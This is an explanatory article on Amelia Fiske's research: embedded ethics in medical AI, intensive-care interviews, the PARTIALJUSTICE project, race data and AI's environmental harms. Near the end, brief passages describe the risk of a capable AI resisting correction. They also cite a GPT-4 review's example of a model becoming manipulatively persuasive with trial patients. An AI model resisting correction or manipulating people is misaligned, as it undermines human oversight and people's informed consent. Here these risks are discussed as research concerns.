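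The embedded researchers then interviewed engineers about their careers, their daily routines and what they thought their work was for. They concluded that the engineers' ideas about healthcare shaped which robots they designed. Nursing students discussed scenarios of robots in care and, although they had no experience with the technology, suggested setups that the research team had not thought of. At a workshop, engineers and nurses built care robots out of LEGO and explained what values their models stood for. They also agreed on a framework for responsible robotics that included early attention to ethics, design centered on care, and values such as compassion and autonomy.

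*Embedded Ethics in Practice* reports that the framework helped reorient the project's work, but it doesn't identify any part of a robot that was changed as a result. Buyx doesn't say what happened to the doors. The most concrete product was a published set of design requirements for a data recorder in a care robot, which ethicists, lawyers and engineers worked on together. Fiske is not an author of the separate papers on the engineers and the nursing students, so the project is better evidence about the method than about her own work.

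Other projects had clearer results. In METHAD, two software engineers, a doctor and an ethicist built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. They included quality of life after treatment as an input so that the algorithm would not rely on life expectancy alone. Because the team was so small, the ethicist was more of an inventor than an observer. In MedAIcine, researchers tested models that look for anomalies in chest X-rays. The gap in performance between men and women was wider among old patients than among young ones, and the models performed worst for old women. Checking by sex alone or age alone would have understated this. The finding is useful, but Willem and colleagues do not report that anyone corrected the models.

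### Independence, pay and "ethics washing"

An ethicist who works alongside engineers every day, on a contract that ends with their project, has reasons not to raise objections. McLennan and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2022 paper, and cite Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who left Google after a dispute over a paper, as an example of how unequal power can be. They accept that regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to prevent "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethics as publicity. When the Technical University of Munich asked Buyx how to avoid this, she replied, "That's not something we can be certain of avoiding." She put her hopes in openness and a willingness to listen, and added that making AI ethical would ultimately take laws. A company that only wants the publicity will not listen, so preventing the worst cases depends on the law.

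The Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation funded the pilot. For commercial projects, McLennan and colleagues expect that companies will eventually pay for ethicists because they can help prevent expensive scandals. This is hard to reconcile with their criticism of RRI. They want to keep ethics separate from the effort to make products acceptable, but a company that hires ethicists to avoid scandals is paying them to help with that effort. It will tend to prefer ethicists who spot embarrassing problems to those who ask whether the product should exist. Public money would only partly solve this problem. Burema (2025), in *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, draws on her own experience at an academic institution and still lists conflicts of interest among the difficulties of the job.

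Cost is a problem in universities too. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time position for the whole project. They acknowledge that many projects cannot afford this, particularly in poorer countries, and suggest that such projects embed someone only for selected phases.

Still, *AI ethicists dirty hands problem* (2022) describes the risk that ethicists who stay outside development teams will have no influence and come across as cranks. Losing some independence is probably worth it to be present when the team makes design decisions, provided that someone other than the developer pays the ethicist.

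Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, raise a different problem. In their reading, embedded ethics brings theory into a team through a person, so everything depends on that person's judgment. Two ethicists could reach opposite conclusions about similar systems, and nobody would have criteria for choosing between them. The ethicist could also manipulate the team, or the team could ignore the ethicist. The requirement to state and justify one's theory answers part of this, since it lets others see where two ethicists disagree. Experts in many fields also disagree about hard cases. But Bleher and Braun quote McLennan's group asking how to judge whether an embedded ethicist has done a good job, and the 2022 paper says only that the field needs clear standards of practice.

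Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026), writing from New Zealand, raise the objection that best fits Fiske's own history. In *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, they observe that embedded ethics centers on ethicists and developers, and that the toolbox suggests ways to involve users but does not require it. The Geriatronics examples support them. Willem and colleagues describe focus groups and workshops with nurses and nursing students, but not with the older people who would live with the robots. More recent work at TUM does better on this point. In *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation*, embedded researchers asked patients and physical therapists for their views while engineers were still developing PhysioMio, a wearable device for people recovering from a stroke.

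### "AI ethics is not a panacea"

Embedded ethicists can also be so close to a project that they overlook larger questions outside it, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health systems. The ethicists in a European cancer-care project, who favor embedding, raise this concern about their own work in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*.

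Fiske had co-authored a related argument in October 2020. *AI Ethics Is Not a Panacea* (McLennan, Lee and colleagues, 2020) discusses a commercial algorithm, affecting millions of American patients, that was meant to identify people who needed extra care. Its designers had left race out to avoid bias and used the cost of past care as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the algorithm badly underestimated how ill Black patients were.

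An alert ethicist on the team might have caught that. McLennan and colleagues ask whether a different measure, such as the probability of death, would have made the algorithm fair. They doubt it, because critically ill patients die more often in hospitals that mainly serve minorities, even after adjusting for severity of illness. Choosing a different variable would not correct the unequal care reflected in the data. McLennan and colleagues call for more diverse development teams and for designing systems together with marginalized communities that technology has harmed, which is also the starting point of PARTIALJUSTICE. Three of the four authors had proposed embedded ethics a few months before, so they presumably never thought it would be enough.

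### Does embedding improve the systems?

Willem and colleagues call their methods "tested", but their test consisted of using the methods and finding them helpful. They do not compare their projects with similar ones that had no ethicist, and they are judging a method they invented themselves. Developers seem to want the help. In the focus groups behind *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, participants themselves suggested putting bioethicists on research teams. This is evidence of demand, but not of any benefit to patients. In *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, Tigard (2025) recommends embedded ethics to companies as a "more effective" path than traditional approaches, but the evidence does not yet show that it is.

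A controlled trial would be difficult, since no two AI projects are alike. The public reporting that the 2022 guidance already recommends would be an easier start. If each team published the issues its ethicist raised, what the team did about them and which remained unresolved, outsiders could at least count how often the design changed.

### Interviews in the pandemic and in intensive care

Fiske's Technical University of Munich profile lists about a dozen publications on Covid-19 from 2020 to 2022, nearly half of her output. Many were based on interviews and written with McLennan and Buyx. They deal with lockdown rules, vaccines, inequality and solidarity. She also took part in a study of solidarity in nine European and twelve Latin American countries. Two of the projects concerned contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near an infected person. Bettina Zimmermann led one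 on German-speaking countries in April 2020, and Gabrielle Samuel led one on public perceptions in the United Kingdom. Germany had not yet launched its app at the time of Zimmermann's study, so the Germans in it were responding to a proposal, which is when embedded ethicists would want to hear from them.

Fiske did her largest interview study on AI with McLennan and Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive care physician and researcher at MIT. *Building a house without foundations* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi 2024) reports on interviews with 59 intensive care professionals in 24 countries, including 41 doctors, 11 nurses and four pharmacists. The researchers held the interviews by phone or video between December 2021 and August 2022. They chose most participants to cover different professions and regions, and found others through recommendations.

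All participants were broadly positive about AI. Many hoped it would help them keep track of more data than one person can follow, for instance by warning them when a patient was getting worse. They worried about biased systems, about who would be responsible if AI acted in place of a clinician, and about younger colleagues losing skills or looking at the screen instead of the patient. Most were not much troubled by algorithms that nobody can explain. They already relied on machines they didn't understand, and cared more about proof that a system was safe and useful.

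Surprisingly, most participants described units that kept records on paper or were only partly digital, where staff might read numbers off a monitor and type them into a computer. The main divide was between a few large hospitals in rich countries, which had the data systems that AI needs, and nearly all other hospitals, in rich and poor countries alike. Some participants in poorer countries lacked a stable electricity supply. A doctor in a rich country said they would use a million dollars to open two more intensive care beds rather than buy an AI system.

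Participants also complained that developers built tools without asking clinicians what they needed. One called most AI applications "solutions looking for problems". These complaints support the case for involving people other than developers early, though participants wanted doctors and nurses, not ethicists.

McLennan and colleagues conclude that it is unethical to invest massive resources in AI without also building the digital foundations, and that intensive care units should not use AI until they meet certain preconditions, which professional societies should define. The interviews support the paper's description of hospitals better than its ethical conclusions. No country contributed more than five participants, so the study can't show how many hospitals are ready, although similar accounts from such different places make the general picture believable. Calling the spending unethical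 also assumes that the money could have gone to hospital computers instead, which is plausible for a health ministry's budget but much less so for a technology company's.

The authors thought AI was unlikely to be used routinely in most of these units "any time soon". They meant tools that depend on a steady supply of digital patient data, not the language models behind chatbots, since the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. A nurse in a unit with paper charts can use a chatbot on a phone whether or not the hospital has prepared for it.

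## Justice for people harmed by AI, and her present role

Fiske's current project, PARTIALJUSTICE, starts with people who have far less influence over AI than intensive care doctors do, such as data workers in India and community health workers in Zimbabwe. She wants them to help define the harm AI does to them and design the response. The project began in 2025 and has not yet reported any fieldwork, so any assessment rests mainly on its plan. The plan looks well suited to finding harms that developers overlook, but weaker on harms that show up only in statistics and on changing systems that other people built far away.

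### Her post, the grant and the 2026 award

In September 2024, the European Research Council awarded Fiske a Starting Grant for PARTIALJUSTICE. Starting Grants go to early-career scientists and are worth up to €1.5 million, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Dr. Amelia Fiske earns ERC grant funding for research project* (2024). Fiske was still a senior researcher at the university when Falling Walls interviewed her in 2026.

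Her Technical University of Munich profile dates the grant from April 2025 to March 2029, while the university's project page, *PARTIALJUSTICE*, gives September 2025 to August 2030. The later dates are almost certainly right, because the university's job advertisement from April 2025, *Wissenschaftliches Personal* (2025), offered a four-year post on the project starting that September, which would have run past the end date on her profile.

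The Falling Walls Foundation (2026) announced in August that Fiske was one of three winners of its Women's Impact Award, chosen from 159 applications. The top title went to Manali Mukherjee of McMaster University in Canada, who uses blood markers to study long Covid (Falling Walls Foundation, *Women's Impact Award* page). The jury saw "outstanding promise" in the winning projects. PARTIALJUSTICE is in its first year, so it is too early to say much more about it.

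### What participatory algorithmic justice means

Algorithmic justice is the question of whom AI systems harm and what those people are owed. In Fiske's participatory version, the affected communities help answer both. In *Giving a voice to those affected by AI*, her summary for the EU's research database CORDIS, she contrasts this approach with two common responses to AI's problems, the principles that ethicists and social scientists have mostly written and the technical fixes that developers have mostly looked for.

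The usual technical fix uses a fairness metric, a number that compares how a system treats different groups. A developer might measure how often face recognition misidentifies women and men, then adjust the model until the two error rates are close. This is worth doing, but somebody first has to choose which groups to compare and which errors to measure. A system that is equally accurate for everyone could also still help the police watch one neighborhood more than the rest. A principle such as "avoid harm" applies to that case but doesn't specify who decides whether being watched is a harm.

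Fiske told Falling Walls that community partners are "co-researchers" who are best placed to find ways of fighting harm from AI on their own terms. They would help choose the problem, whereas embedded ethics starts inside the development team. This promises more than ordinary consultation, in which a company or ministry typically presents a plan for a problem already chosen, listens to comments from the people affected and makes the decision itself. Whether the project really differs from consultation will depend on what happens when a community and the researchers disagree, and Fiske's public descriptions of it don't say who would make the final decision.

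Davis and Williams (2026) also want to move away from fairness. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, they argue that algorithmic fairness perpetually fails and that repair and redress should replace it. Fiske shares their interest in redress, but her paper on race data gives reasons not to abandon measurement.

### From fieldwork to a public map

The method begins with ethnographic fieldwork, in which a researcher tries to understand one key concern that a community has with AI. The researchers and the community then work out interventions to address it in participatory design workshops. Fiske hasn't said what these interventions will look like, as they depend on what the fieldwork finds. Finally, the project will present its research through graphic stories and a public online map, formats Fiske had used in Ecuador in her graphic novel and the water-mapping project.

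Fiske's one detailed example so far is what she calls a "counter AI narrative", a story told from the point of view of people whom AI has pushed aside. It comes from a woman who led work on standards for algorithmic accountability in Latin America. Officials had promised that an AI program would bring services to marginalized women more efficiently and at lower cost. The woman found that it wasted public money and failed the group it was meant to help. Fiske is now working with her and a graphic artist to turn this into a co-authored visual story.

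Fiske does not name the country or the program in the interview, so nobody can check the account yet. A co-authored comic is a good way to reach people who would not read an audit. But the narrator is an expert who investigated the program, and the women who needed the services may have a different story. For instance, some of them might have wanted the program fixed, while an accountability expert might want it shut down.

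### The field sites have changed

The sites that TUM announced in 2024 differ a good deal from those Fiske listed in 2026:

| Area of AI | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Border controls | Europe | not listed |
| Health | Africa | Zimbabwe |
| Data work | Latin America | India |
| Courts | not listed | Colombia |
| Environmental effects | not listed | Germany and the UK |

Fiske has not publicly explained the changes, but hiring is one likely reason. In February 2026 the project was still recruiting through a Technical University of Munich job advertisement, *Postdoctoral Research Associate in Participatory Approaches to Artificial Intelligence and Justice* (2026). Applicants had to propose an ethnographic project of their own and speak a second language well enough to lead public workshops in it, so the sites will partly depend on the languages and contacts of whoever gets the job.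 The environmental site also fits a paper on climate that Fiske published in 2025.

The loss of border controls as a test case matters because they were perhaps the hardest and most useful test of whether the method can help people without power. A migrant at a border can hardly refuse an AI system and has no vote in the country that uses it.

By May 2026, the institute's publication list, the Technical University of Munich's *Publications*, had one paper from that year with Fiske as an author, about Covid-19 certificates. Nothing listed for 2026 came from PARTIALJUSTICE fieldwork, which is unsurprising because ethnography is slow.

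### Who speaks for a community?

People who live in the same place often want different things from AI. Fiske, Radhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change and health*, describe the Mexican city of Querétaro, where data centers use an estimated 15 billion liters of water a year, about 13% of the metropolitan area's consumption, during worsening droughts. Google has projected that data centers will create more than 117,000 jobs by 2030. Residents who run out of water and residents who hope for one of those jobs could both claim to speak for Querétaro. A workshop that invited only the activists would get a clear answer, but it might be wrong because it left out residents who want the jobs.

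Long fieldwork helps with this, because a researcher who stays for months will meet people who would never come to a meeting, but it doesn't remove the researcher's influence. Fiske's team picks the countries and holds the money, and its new members arrive with a research proposal already written. A simple safeguard would be to publish who took part in each workshop, who declined, and what the participants couldn't agree on.

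A harder problem with the claim that communities are best placed to identify the tools they need is that people often can't tell when an algorithm has harmed them. The Black patients whom the American care algorithm passed over had no way of knowing that a white patient with the same illnesses would have scored higher. Researchers could show this only by comparing many patients' records, and only because those records included race. Listening to patients would have revealed that their care was poor, but not that the algorithm was making it worse.

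### Whether clinics should record race

Fiske, Blacker and colleagues (2025) took up this problem in *Weighing the benefits and risks of collecting race and ethnicity data*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Many countries do not record patients' race or ethnicity. Without that information, it is difficult to find bias in a medical algorithm's training data or recommendations, and therefore difficult to build tools that don't exclude the people medicine has already served worst.

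But the data can also cause harm. Racial categories mean different things in different countries and change over time. A doctor or an engineer may mistake them for biological facts and miss the poverty or discrimination behind a difference in health. A government can misuse a list of who belongs to which group, a danger that Fiske and colleagues tie to histories of exclusion, genocide and colonialism. They recommend carefully balancing the risks of collecting the data against the risks of not having it.

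That is sensible, but a health ministry would still have most of the decision to make. France offers one possible compromise. *Social disparities in the frequency and severity of triple-negative breast cancer* (2026), a study from a Paris university hospital, describes the rules. French law generally prohibits statistics on race or ethnicity. Since a 2007 ruling by the Constitutional Court, however, researchers with special authorization may collect facts about ancestry, such as a person's earlier nationality, and in specific surveys may ask which group people feel they belong to. Under rules like these, researchers could test a medical algorithm for bias on a sample of patients without putting race in every patient's file. However, the smaller sample would miss bias against small groups.

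Even if hospitals everywhere collected data on race, errors in the data could make a bias check fail without anyone noticing. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (2025) describes hospitals that record race inconsistently and staff who misclassify patients.

Fiske is also involved in a comparative study of how Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom govern health data. The German Research Foundation is funding the study from 2025 to 2028. Her Technical University of Munich profile describes the study's subject as "health data justice", a term she had used in a 2024 commentary on precision medicine, written with James Shaw and Sharifah Sekalala.

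### Climate, health and AI

In the climate paper, published in *The Lancet Global Health*, Fiske and her coauthors say that AI for global health is adding to the problems it is supposed to solve. Data centers need electricity, water and metals. Supplying these warms the climate, pollutes the air and can leave less water for local people. The resulting illness falls mainly on poorer countries with weak health systems, which are also the least likely to benefit from medical AI. Fiske and her coauthors therefore want environmental damage to be central to AI ethics. Current guidelines tend to either treat it as part of "sustainability" or leave it out.

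They cite estimates that AI could require 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water in 2027, more than Denmark uses, and that pollution linked to AI computing could cause 1,300 premature deaths a year in the United States by 2030. They also note that Chevron, the company in the Ecuador lawsuit, is among the oil companies working with cloud providers to find and extract more oil.

Some of the paper's figures are weaker evidence than they seem. It says that cooling a small American data center takes 2,000 times as much water as one person in Nigeria uses, which is as much as a Nigerian village of 2,000 people uses. It also cites a forecast of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, but gives no estimate of AI's share. Most importantly, the totals cover all kinds of AI. A program that reads chest X-rays in a rural clinic may account for a tiny part of them, so the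 claim that AI "cannot be a force for good in global health" until its environmental harms are addressed is too strong. The argument about fairness is more convincing, since people near a data center are exposed to its environmental harms whatever the computing is for.

Fiske and colleagues widen each of the familiar principles of AI ethics. Transparency should include requiring data center owners to disclose their energy and water use. An assessment of a tool that improves malaria care should include the harm from a warmer climate, in which such diseases spread more easily. Their best point is about justice. They ask whether the same money would do more good if it paid for basic clinics, medicines and decent wages for staff. That comparison matters even for a tool with no carbon footprint.

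The recommendations are unusually concrete for a paper on AI ethics:

- Journals should require researchers to report the carbon footprint of their AI.
- Funders should ask applicants to estimate and reduce the damage, and should be able to stop paying those who don't comply.
- Auditors should combine checks for bias with environmental impact assessments like those in the oil industry.
- Lawmakers should set binding standards. The authors call the EU's AI Act a missed opportunity because it leaves environmental harm out of its risk categories.
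- Countries should cooperate on energy use, and universities and companies should reward people who choose less polluting computing.

The third item is a little surprising from Fiske. Her 2017 chapter on environmental impact assessments of oil production in Ecuador has an unflattering title, *Bounded Impacts, Boundless Promise*. An assessment would do little for Querétaro if the developer paid for it and nobody enforced it.

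### Can a workshop change a system built elsewhere?

Most of those recommendations address journals, funders and governments, none of which will attend a PARTIALJUSTICE workshop. How much a workshop can achieve will probably depend on who controls the system. A Colombian court can decide how its judges use AI, and a data center in Germany or Britain usually needs planning permission, so local people have something to bargain with. Data workers in India have less leverage if their clients are abroad and can send the work to another country. In Zimbabwe, much may depend on whether a health project's donors are willing to listen.

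In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, the founder of Measure, a group that does community-led evaluation, argues that collective action, especially by the people closest to harm, is the most effective way to change AI systems. That is plausible where people can vote, strike or sue. A comic and a map could help them organize but can't replace a law. Fiske and her coauthors seem to agree, since they write in the climate paper that big technology companies cannot be left to police themselves.

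### Is inequality the most concerning thing about AI?

In her project summary on CORDIS, Fiske contends that "the most concerning aspect of AI" is that it worsens existing structural inequalities and creates new ones. She means inequalities built into institutions and economies, as opposed to one person's prejudice.

There is good evidence that AI does this, including the American care algorithm and the wrongful arrests that Fiske lists in her summary. *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which language models sent agitated Black patients to prison and equivalent white patients to the hospital. The climate paper makes a similar argument about whole countries. This evidence shows that the harm is already happening, but showing that it is worse than every other danger from AI would take a comparison that Fiske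 does not make in the summary.

Other researchers are more worried about losing control of AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people without knowing how to give them the goals they intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals might resist correction, and people might not get a second chance, whereas they can at least reform an unequal society.

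If the chance of such an outcome is even a few percent, it is hard to see how inequality could rank first in possible harm. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible will side with Fiske. Her ranking is easier to defend as a judgment about harm that AI has already done, or about what an anthropologist is well placed to work on.

Fiske has co-authored one passage that touches on loss of control. The GPT-4 review, on which she is the second of 13 authors, lists "power-seeking" among the risks that OpenAI had examined, and defines it as a model's ability to pursue long-term goals beyond what its developers intended. Its medical example is mild: a model that recruits patients for clinical trials learns to be too persuasive, so that patients no longer give properly informed consent. The passage does not estimate how likely a loss of control is or compare it with bias.

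The review was an experiment in holding a company to academic standards. It assessed OpenAI's report on GPT-4, downloaded in March 2023, as if it were a journal submission, with comments from 12 reviewers in six countries. It praised the extensive testing and OpenAI's account of the risks, but objected that the company kept its training data secret, gave users little idea of how confident the model was in an answer, and said too little about the people whose ratings had shaped the model's behavior. It called for more openness about data, standards of confidence for uses such as medicine, monitoring after release, and a process for reviewing industry research.

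GPT-4 is long out of date, but those requests would be equally useful to people worried about bias and people worried about control. The reviewers could not legally force OpenAI to answer and had to rely mainly on what the company had chosen to publish.
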